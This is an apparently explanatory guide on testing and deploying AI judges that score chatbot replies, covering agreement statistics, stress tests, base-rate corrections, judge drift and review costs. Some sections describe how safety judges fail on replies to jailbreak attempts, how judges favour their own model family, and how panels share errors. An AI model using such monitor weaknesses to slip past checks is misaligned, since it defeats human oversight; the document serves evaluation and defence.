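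These are comments from a small group, and people can find an explanation helpful without understanding it. A bank can test understanding directly, for example by giving one version of a refusal letter to 30 people and another to 30 others, then asking everyone what decided the outcome, what would change it and how to appeal. The bank can take the right answers from its paired tests and its appeals procedure. A judge can mark the replies against those answers, with a person checking a sample.

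The readers should resemble the bank's customers, including people who skim. They should answer without help from the bank's staff, who already know what the letter is supposed to mean. Readers may understand a letter that gives a false reason and still be misled, so the bank should check the reason before it tests the wording.

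## Testing a judge before relying on it

A judge's results on one kind of material are a poor guide to its results on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on public test sets. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, the chat answers on which Zheng and colleagues had tested GPT-4, and 20th on JudgeBench, where every item has an objectively right answer. A shop that wants to use a judge on its chatbot's replies therefore has to test it on those replies, roughly in this order:

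1. Draw a random sample of real replies.
2. Add violations, because a random sample will contain very few.
3. Have at least three people label every reply independently.
4. Write the judge's prompt with one part of the labelled replies and measure the judge on the rest.
5. Alter some replies in controlled ways and check that the verdict changes only when it should.

### Collecting and labelling replies

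If 1% of the shop's replies break its toxicity policy, a random sample of 300 will contain about three violations, which is far too few to measure what share the judge catches. The table shows the plausible range for the true share when a judge catches 80% of the violations in a test.

| Violations in the test | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 38–96% |
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% |
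| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |

The shop can find more violations in customer complaints, or have its staff write some. Written violations are often easier to spot than natural ones, as with the planted errors in HaluEval, so the shop should record where each one came from. It should also include replies that its existing filter passed, because otherwise the test will leave out the violations the filter misses. A sample with added violations can be used to measure how well the judge detects them, but estimating how common they are in live traffic requires a separate correction.

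The annotators should work from the same rubric as the judge and label each reply before they see its verdict. They also need to record what they did. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 research papers in which people rated long machine-written texts. Only about half included the raters' guidelines or justified the choice of qualities to rate. Without such details, a later reader who is told that a judge agrees with people can't tell what standard those people used.

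Suppose the shop has 400 labelled replies. It can use 200 to write and revise the prompt, and keep the other 200 for the final measurement. Near-identical replies belong in the same half. The shop needs a separate half for measurement because, when it tries many prompts, the best score is partly due to luck. If it compares ten prompts on 100 replies, and all ten are 80% accurate and make independent errors, the best score will be about 86% on average. If somebody revises the prompt after reading the judge's errors on the second half, the shop needs new replies for the final measurement.

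Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that language models have memorised parts of popular benchmarks, so a judge may have seen the items in a public test set during training. It can't have memorised the shop's own labels if they were never published.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose people consider 95 of 100 replies safe and five toxic. The first judge in the table always answers "safe", and the second tries to tell toxic replies from safe ones.

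| | Always "safe" | Second judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic replies caught | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Safe replies flagged | 0 of 95 | 4 of 95 |
| Agreement with people | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95% | 87.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

The first judge never answers "toxic", so chance alone predicts its 95% agreement and kappa is 0.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of violations in the test. If the shop tested the second judge on 50 toxic and 50 safe replies and its error rates stayed the same, kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.76. Sensitivity and specificity wouldn't change, so the shop should report them alongside kappa and the share of violations.

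On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the 21 judges agreed with people 79 to 85% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance explains only part of the gap, because the raw figures also leave out the pairs that people called ties. Agreement between human annotators also looks weaker when corrected for chance. When Mei and colleagues trained three people to extract facts from research papers, their yes/no answers matched the lead researchers' 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

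### When people disagree

Suppose the chatbot writes, "As I already explained, we can't take back worn shoes." Three of five annotators call this dismissive and two don't. Under a majority vote, the reply would get the same label as replies that all five flagged, and a judge that passed it would be marked as wrong as one that passed a slur. The shop should keep the vote counts and report the judge's results separately for unanimous and divided replies.

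The shop should then find out why people disagreed. If the two who passed the reply thought that "dismissive" didn't cover true statements, the rubric is unclear. The shop can add a rule and have people label new replies with it. In FaithBench, agreement rose sharply after the annotators discussed their differences. But people may agree after a discussion because they are tired of arguing, so annotators who weren't part of it would test the new rule better.

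Sometimes people read the rule the same way and still disagree, as they did over the children's names in the privacy study by Wu and colleagues. More precise wording won't help then, so somebody at the shop has to decide, or the software has to pass such replies to a person.

An item can also have more than one right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that using the usual validation methods could lead to choosing a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for this. A simple precaution is to let annotators tick every label they would accept. High agreement on items that people are very unsure about also deserves some suspicion, since Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which such uncertainty made a judge's correlation with people look better than it was.

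### Comparing the judge with individual annotators

Individual people don't match the majority perfectly either, so a kappa of 0.6 may be poor for one task and as good as any person achieves on another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the judge with one annotator at a time. For each item, it leaves out one annotator and checks whether that person or the judge agrees better with the others.

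Suppose Ada and Ben call a reply toxic, Cleo calls it safe, and the judge calls it toxic.

| Left out | Labels of the other two | Left-out person matches | Judge matches | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | Toxic, safe | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Tie |
| Ben | Toxic, safe | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Tie |
| Cleo | Toxic, toxic | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Judge does better |

Ties count for both sides, so if the judge does at least as well as Ada on 90% of replies and she does at least as well as the judge on 93%, the judge trails her by three points. The test allows a judge to trail by a margin because it costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 10 points when the annotators are crowdworkers, 15 when they are skilled and 20 when they are experts. The judge counts as beating Ada if a statistical test shows that its true shortfall is below the margin. If it beats at least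 half of the annotators, it can replace one of them. The method needs at least three annotators and often works with 50 to 100 items.

With the right kind of prompt, at least one of six models passed the test on nine of ten labelled datasets. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and for consistency, which measures whether a summary agrees with its article. Passing a test on relevancy is therefore not evidence that a judge can check faithfulness.

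Because ties count for both sides, the basic test can pass a judge that catches no violations when violations are rare. If three annotators agree on all 100 replies above, five of which are toxic, the judge that always answers "safe" ties with each person on 95 replies and loses on five. It passes because it trails by five points, significantly less than a margin of ten. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for uneven labels, and a shop that tests a safety check should use it or include many more violations.

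*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that also works when different people label different items. For each item, the software draws three human labels and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares chance-corrected agreement in these mixed panels with agreement among people alone, and repeats the comparison on many random resamples. By default, a judge passes if the data show that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. The judge that always answers "safe" would fail because it would cut Krippendorff's alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

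Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, 35% of the combinations of model and collection passed. With the best prompt for each combination, 47% passed, though this figure is slightly too high because they chose the prompts on the same data. No model passed on one collection about hate speech. About 100 items were often enough. One collection of photographs had known right answers, so they could use it to check the method itself. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

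A judge can pass overall and still fail for one group of people. Omar and colleagues tested models on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people of different backgrounds rated for safety. Four models passed when they pooled the annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. A shop with customers from many backgrounds could run the same check if it has three labels per reply from each group.

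The test is of little use when annotators hardly agree with one another, because the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. In simulations, random labels began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only for agreement of at least 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators.

### Stress tests

Testing the judge on labelled replies shows how often it is right on that sample. To find out what influences its verdicts, the evaluator can run a stress test, changing one thing and comparing the new verdict with the original.

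The simplest test is to run the same input several times. It catches a vague rubric or an erratic model, but stable verdicts can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of their judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but also the most affected by the order of the answers. *The Stability Trap* (2026) studied judges that checked whether outputs followed instructions. Their verdicts stayed the same over 99% of the time, but their reasons were only about 19% stable for instructions that involved counting. Staff who use the judge's reasons to fix the chatbot should compare those reasons between runs too.

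When a judge compares two answers, the evaluator should show it both orders. A judge that ignores position would then pick the first answer half the time. Norman and colleagues found that judges' rates differed from one half by amounts ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in that measure, so they also counted every verdict that changed. Swapping the answers changed about 9% of the median judge's verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For a judge that scores one reply at a time, the order of the questions it is asked can matter just as much, as it did for Gemma 3 4B in Dussert's test.

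Comparisons also allow a check that needs no human labels. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) test whether a judge's preferences are consistent. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C, and it contradicts itself if it doesn't. A judge that passes this test can still be consistently wrong.

Length seems to affect judges' verdicts less than it did in 2023, when several studies found that judges favoured long answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges they studied, but they used one prompt for comparisons and caution against generalising. A correlation across different answers is also an indirect measure of length bias, since a longer answer may really be better. A more informative test is to pad a reply with sentences that add nothing and see whether its score rises.

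An evaluator testing whether a judge favours its own family of models needs more than average scores, because that family's answers may be better. Jacovi and colleagues saw models rate their own answers slightly higher than other models' answers. Chehbouni and colleagues cite later work on "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a model trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. A shop whose chatbot and judge come from the same company could have people label replies from that chatbot and from one made by another company. If the judge misses 25% of the violations in its own family's replies and 10% in the other's, the shop has good reason to change judges.

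### The Judge Reliability Harness

Free software from the research organisation RAND includes several of these tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model rewrites each reply, for example as a paraphrase or with extra blank lines. It also produces a "label flip", a version on the same topic that deserves the opposite verdict. People can accept, edit or reject each rewritten item before it goes to the judge.

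Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on three sets of texts. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain harmful requests, and those in FORTRESS focus on public safety. PERSUADE contains school essays graded from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges.

| Change to the text | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
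| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (repeated runs) | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Blank lines, spaces or indents | 50–62% | 73–83% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Label flip | 63% | 50% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes harm judges' accuracy more than paraphrasing does. The first row makes this less certain, because on PERSUADE the judges matched the expected grade on only 38% of unchanged essays. Their low scores after formatting changes therefore don't show that formatting caused the errors. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more harm than formatting. Only HarmBench clearly fits the conclusion. Each test also used only about ten texts, so a single text could change a judge's result by about ten percentage points.

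The scoring is part of the problem. The software compares each verdict with the expected label, so a judge fails the stability test if it was wrong about the original and stays wrong after a harmless edit. Anyone using the software should also compare each verdict with the judge's verdict on the original, to separate instability from error.

The label flips are worrying even with such small samples. A judge that misses every edit will pass any test that uses only harmless ones, and these judges detected only half to two-thirds of the changes that mattered. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness with scientific claims. Every set of stress tests therefore needs edits that should change the verdict. For the shop, these could include changing a return period from 30 days to 90 or adding one insult to a polite refusal.

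People also need to check the edits. In a fourth test, a model altered 16 records of AI agents at work to make them break the rubric, and people had to correct 14 of them. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, then missed five of the 16 violations, and the other three judges missed two each.

### Judges used on unfamiliar outputs

A judge can pass all these tests and fail later because the outputs it judges change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in safety research. Developers usually validate safety judges on ordinary harmful and harmless replies. Researchers then use the same judges to count how often people can trick a model into a harmful reply, and the replies to such attempts often look different from those used in validation.

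Four open models replied to 100 harmful requests, some plain and some written to get round the models' safeguards. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, flagged some of the replies as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies on a five-point scale. They rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, so the rest of this sample were false alarms.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges' accuracy ranged from about 51% to 59%, and changing their decision thresholds hardly helped. A judge's accuracy could also vary with the model that wrote the replies. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

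The judges would do better on the full set of replies than these figures suggest, because StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals, which are the easiest to classify. Nobody labelled the replies StrongREJECT judged harmless, so the number of harmful replies it missed is unknown. The annotators also counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. A judge with a narrower definition of harm would label some of these replies differently without being wrong by that definition. The four judges are specialised classifiers that predate the current generation of models.

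The result still shows that a good validation score can mean little once the material changes. The shop should label a fresh sample when it replaces its chatbot's model, adds a language or starts handling a new kind of request. If it changes the judge model, it should repeat the full test.

### Adding more judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), an article on the news site IT Brief, describes guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. Google advises teams to score the same output several times and treat large swings in the score as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. It also recommends comparing the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure of agreement, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most outputs are fine. Finally, teams should use several judges, either with one criterion each or with at least two different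 models scoring the same output.

The first two parts agree well with the evidence above, and separate criteria keep a polished style from raising the score for accuracy. The advice to compare two models needs more care, because disagreement between judges is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. According to Lagonsin, Google suggests that consensus between models can help teams notice when their evaluation gets worse, without immediate human review. But Schwinn and colleagues found kinds of requests on which their four judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When all the other judges misjudged a reply, the remaining one usually did too. Rao and Callison-Burch saw similar shared errors in newer models. A shop with two judges should have its staff review the disagreements and a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree.

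### Whether agreement with people establishes validity

Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers and companies adopted judges before anyone had shown that the scores measure the qualities they are named after. They think this enthusiasm rests on the assumptions that judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap.

Support for the first assumption comes mostly from correlations with human scores. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity, where a new measure gains credibility by tracking an accepted one. The argument only works if the accepted measure is sound. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human ratings of machine-written text, which found vague instructions and no shared definitions of the qualities people rated. When a judge matches such ratings, it's unclear what quality it has measured.

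They challenge the second assumption by citing studies in which models replaced the written criteria with their own interpretation and confused qualities such as fluency and relevance. Scores for several criteria may then all reflect one overall impression. The shop can look for this by checking whether the judge's scores for two criteria rise and fall together much more than people's do. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose a related check that measures how much of a judge's overall verdict its rubric scores explain. They found severe inconsistencies on Arena-Hard Auto, a popular benchmark that relies on judges.

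The objection to scale is that developers now use judges to train models as well as to test them. A model trained to score well with one judge may also score well with similar judges, whether or not it has become safer. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the low price per verdict leaves out the energy the models use and the income that human annotators lose. These costs matter, but they don't affect whether a particular score is accurate.

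Defenders of judges can reply that the alternatives have the same defect. Word-overlap measures such as BLEU became standard even though they often agree only weakly with people's judgments. The review by Mei and colleagues shows that human ratings are hardly better documented, and Narayanan's two panels of raters disagreed about the same summaries. Chehbouni and colleagues would accept most of this, since their argument depends on the poor state of human ratings.

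The reply fairly answers anyone who would reject judges but go on trusting undocumented human scores. It doesn't make a judge valid, though, and it arguably weakens the case for judges, because the main evidence for them is their agreement with doubtful labels. Also, five annotators with different habits will partly cancel out one another's mistakes, while a single judge can repeat the same mistake on every reply the shop sends.

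The better response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's ratings. For faithfulness, the policy document with an altered return period provides this, because the shop knows the right verdict in advance. For privacy, the shop can plant an invented customer's address in the order records and check whether the judge flags every reply that reveals the address to someone else. For relevancy, it can check whether customers who received low-scoring replies were more likely to ask the same question again.

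## Using judge scores on live traffic

A judge that passes its tests can still raise mostly false alarms in daily use, because violations are much rarer in live traffic than in a test set. Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day and 50 of them are toxic. On labelled replies, the shop measured the judge's sensitivity at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.98.

| | Toxic | Acceptable | All |
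| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Passed | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 flags (18%) are correct. The judge flags 2.44% of the answers, nearly five times the true rate of 0.5%. The flag rate also understates improvement. If the shop halved the number of toxic answers to 25, the judge would still flag about 222 answers a day, only 9% fewer.

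### Correcting the flag rate

The flagged answers are the violations the judge catches plus its false alarms:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, that is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 ÷ 0.88 = 0.005, or 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges and adds a confidence interval.

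The interval matters because the shop only has estimates of the judge's two error rates. If the judge's real specificity were 0.975, the same 244 flags would give a toxicity rate of −0.07%, which is impossible. If it were 0.985, they would give 1.06%. An error of half a percentage point in specificity can therefore make toxicity seem absent or twice as common as it is. The table shows the 95% intervals from Lee and colleagues' formula when the shop measures sensitivity on 100 toxic replies and specificity on varying numbers of acceptable ones.

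| Acceptable replies labelled | Interval for the toxicity rate |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 0 to 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 0 to 1.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 to 0.9% |

More toxic test replies would hardly narrow these intervals, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false alarms. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labelling work, the shop would label about 18 acceptable replies for every toxic one, the opposite of the mix it needs to find out whether the judge catches violations. A weak judge also magnifies errors. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the denominator is 0.20, so the division multiplies any error in the numerator by five.

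If violations are this rare, the shop may do better without the correction. Having people label 600 random answers would estimate the toxicity rate more than twice as precisely as using the formula with 600 labeled test replies, 500 acceptable and 100 toxic. Lee and colleagues found that using a judge gives better estimates than human labels alone when the judge is accurate and the true rate is closer to one half. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough to improve on the same number of human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

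Staff could instead read the 244 flagged answers, which would take less work. They would confirm 45 violations, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimated total of 50. Removing the false alarms narrows the interval to roughly 0.35 to 0.65%. This works only if the judge catches the same share of violations in live traffic as in the test, which is doubtful if staff wrote many of the test violations themselves.

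### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine many judge verdicts with a few human labels is prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight papers since 2024 that apply it to AI evaluation. The shop draws a random sample of the day's answers, has people label them, and uses the judge's verdicts on the rest to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++:

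estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find 6 toxic answers in a sample of 1,000 (0.6%), and the judge flags 27 of the same 1,000 (2.7%). The judge flags only 2.44% of all traffic, so the sample probably contains slightly too many toxic answers. The original method sets λ to 1 and gives 0.6 + (2.44 − 2.70) = 0.34%. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For this judge, that is about 0.18, which gives 0.55%.

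With λ at 1, the judge's false alarms add so much noise that the margin of error is nearly double what the shop would get without the judge. With the best λ, the judge reduces the variance by about 15%, which is hardly worth the trouble. But if half of all answers failed the check, as might happen with a strict relevancy rubric, the same judge would reduce the variance by about 70%.

Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference gives biased results if the labelled sample has a different share of violations from the traffic, so a test set with added violations is unsuitable. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use such a set, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the test set and the traffic.

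Fiedler shows how badly that assumption can fail in a comparison of two models. Two judges marked answers to biology exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. A shop that compares two chatbots should measure the judge's error rates on each one's replies.

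### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, ran into the base-rate problem at a much larger scale. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the company's judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second judge disagreed with 94% of those flags. Analysts use the flags to decide what to change in the product, while a separate system handles urgent alerts, so false alarms mostly waste the analysts' time.

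The team revised 21 judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or mishandling a student in crisis. It made three kinds of changes:

- A judge could run up to five times on the same answer, and it raised a flag only if every run failed the answer.
- The team chose a model for each check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on checks of structure and mathematics.
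- Softer rubrics reserved a failure for clear, substantial problems. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail an answer for three phrases of praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and they must visibly crowd out the teaching.

The team measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases and on a separate set of 570 egregious failures.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
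| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Egregious failures caught, by judge | 73–100% | 100% |

The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases and checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. The precision figures also come from synthetic cases, so precision on live traffic could be quite different.

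The perfect score on egregious failures is weak evidence about subtle ones. The team dropped every borderline case, and for most checks it kept a case only if several language models agreed that it was a failure, so failures that models tend to overlook were unlikely to enter the set. The softer rubrics also require judges to pass anything that is a matter of opinion, so the revised system may miss more subtle failures than the old one did, and this test wouldn't detect that. Some judges had only 12 egregious cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 73.5%.

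Runs of the same model tend to repeat its mistakes, so repeated runs helped less than independent ones would have. When MagicSchool kept the rubric unchanged on three critical checks and went from one run to three, the number of flags fell by only about 40% on average. At that rate, the shop's toxicity judge would still raise about 119 false flags a day. If its errors were independent across runs, requiring all three runs to return a fail would leave about 36 true flags a day and almost no false ones. Rohlfs and colleagues think most of the improvement came from the new rubrics.

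The shop shouldn't copy every change. For some checks, MagicSchool counts a failure only if it dominates the whole answer. This makes sense for shallow reasoning but would let a single slur through. Rohlfs and colleagues warn that the unanimity rule is unsuitable for a system that blocks messages, because one lenient run is enough to pass a harmful answer.

### Panels of different judges

Using a panel of different models only partly solves the problem of runs of one model sharing mistakes. Averaging the panel's scores cancels errors when some judges score too high and others too low, but judges from different companies also share mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove those.

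Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one statement follows from another, on items that 100 people had each labelled. The number of effective votes is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

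The panel was right 72.0% of the time on one dataset, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On another, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Many of the items also divided people, so some of these errors are debatable. But on a test of chatbot preferences, the panel's votes were also equivalent to only about two independent votes. Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best judge, so a panel can still protect a shop without labels from choosing a bad judge.

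*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes *Jury-on-Demand*, a method from the bank Wells Fargo that chooses which judges' scores to use for each item. A small model for each of ten judges predicts when that judge will come close to the human score, based on features of the text such as its length, complexity and topic. The system then averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, giving more weight to those predicted to be more reliable.

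| Method for scoring faithfulness | Kendall's tau with people |
| --- | --- |
| Average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights for all ten | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

Part of the gain comes from avoiding judges where they are weak. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the others on short answers but much worse on long ones, and the system rarely chose it for those. But the method needs human scores for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subjects. It also can't help when all the available judges fail on the same item. In those cases, even the highest predicted reliability tended to be low, so a low value is a useful signal to send the item to a person.

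### Thresholds, human review and cost

The right threshold for flagging an answer depends on what the shop does with flagged answers. If it blocked them all, 199 customers a day would lose a good reply, but if staff only read them later, the same errors would take up a few hours of staff time. The table compares three thresholds for the toxicity judge, using invented costs. It assumes that each review costs £1, that reviewers never make mistakes, and that a missed toxic answer costs the shop either £50 or £1,000.

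| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | Missed | Daily cost at £50 per miss | Daily cost at £1,000 per miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1,043 | 2 | £1,143 | £3,043 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.98 | 244 | 5 | £494 | £5,244 |
| High | 0.70 | 0.999 | 45 | 15 | £795 | £15,045 |

The high threshold has by far the best precision, 78%, but it is never the cheapest. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) similarly weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of review to decide when a moderation system should send a verdict to a person. A review is worthwhile when the probability of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs £1 and an undetected error costs £50, that means reviewing any answer with more than a 2% chance of being toxic.

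The judge's own confidence isn't a safe substitute for that probability. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested the rule of trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 85%, aiming for 85% agreement with people. The rule missed that target in every run on two of the four datasets. The shop should set its threshold by checking how often labelled replies at each confidence level are really toxic.

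Doubtful cases can also go to a stronger judge first. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accepted confident verdicts from the cheap decision model Jev and passed the rest to a reasoning judge. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this approach was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-6 for every pair and cost 41% as much. It worked less well on prose without a reference answer and on pairs where a polished style made the worse answer look better.

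The saving depends on how good the first judge is. In one test in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Jev sent 10% of the items to Claude Opus. Together they reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone, at 15% of the cost. A weaker first judge had to send 80% of the items to get equally close. On a harder test, Jev sent 60%. Using a stronger judge from another company also means sending that company the customers' text.

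Running the judge may be the smallest expense. In a 2026 monitoring study, a strong model cost about $0.0016 per verdict. At that price, checking all 10,000 answers would cost about $16 a day. Reading 244 flags at a minute each would take about four hours. Repeated runs needn't cost much if the software stops at the first passing verdict, as MagicSchool's does. With up to three runs per answer, the shop would need fewer than 10,500 calls a day instead of 30,000. Rohlfs and colleagues found that the length of the judge's input affected costs more than the number of runs did.

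Reviewers who see only flagged answers will never find the five toxic answers the judge passes. Checking 500 randomly chosen passed answers a day would turn up a toxic one only about one day in four, so customer complaints will often reveal them sooner.

### When the judge model changes

A provider can update the model behind a judge even when the shop changes nothing. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to the model behind one judge lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the product was fine. Smaller changes are harder to notice. If an update lowered the specificity of the shop's judge from 0.98 to 0.96, the judge would flag 443 answers a day. Correcting that count with the old error rates would give an estimated toxicity rate of 2.8%, more than five times the true rate.

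A fixed set of human-labelled replies can separate the two explanations. If the chatbot gets worse, the judge's scores on those replies stay the same, but if the judge changes, the scores usually change too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with the judge rescoring one of 200 fixed items for every five items in the stream. When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries, and never misclassified it as a change in the product. With only 50 fixed items, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 streams of each kind.

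How often the shop checks the results also matters. Li found that the common practice of running a standard significance test after every new item raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers where nothing had changed. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and over hundreds of tests the overall chance grows. Li's method, which uses a test designed for continuous checking, had a false-alarm rate of 3%. A shop without such a test can rescore the whole set on a fixed schedule and whenever it learns of an update. Rescoring 200 replies every night would add 2% to its judge calls.

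Newer versions of a judge model aren't reliably stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient, and the new Gemma ranked many proposals differently. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each, so someone reading only the justifications wouldn't have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set before switching, and responding differently to each kind of change.

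| What changed | Response |
| --- | --- |
| All scores moved up or down together | Adjust the scale using the fixed set |
| Answers changed places in the ranking | Rescore older answers with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Nearly all answers get the same score | Don't use the new judge for this task |

Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs for these decisions after seeing much of their data, so the cut-offs need further testing. For a yes/no judge, the correction requires the new version's sensitivity and specificity. The shop should also choose a dated model version where the provider offers one, so that it controls when updates happen. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that hospitals keep audit logs and track versions for the same reason.

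The shop still needs freshly labelled samples of live traffic, because the judge may do badly on new kinds of questions that the fixed set doesn't cover.

### What a published score should state

Readers can interpret a judge score only if they know what produced it. For example, the shop would be wrong to take its flag rate literally and report that its chatbot is "97.6% free of toxicity". The table shows what the shop could publish, assuming it labelled 5,000 acceptable and 100 toxic replies.

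| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Judge version | Exact model name and date, settings, one run per answer |
| Prompt | Full text of the toxicity rubric, with its version number |
| Context supplied | The customer's message and the reply, but no order record |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 0.90 on 100 toxic replies, specificity 0.98 on 5,000 acceptable ones, with three people labelling each reply |
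| Sample | All 10,000 answers sent on 1 December |
| Result | 2.44% flagged, corrected estimate 0.5%, 95% interval 0 to 1.1% |

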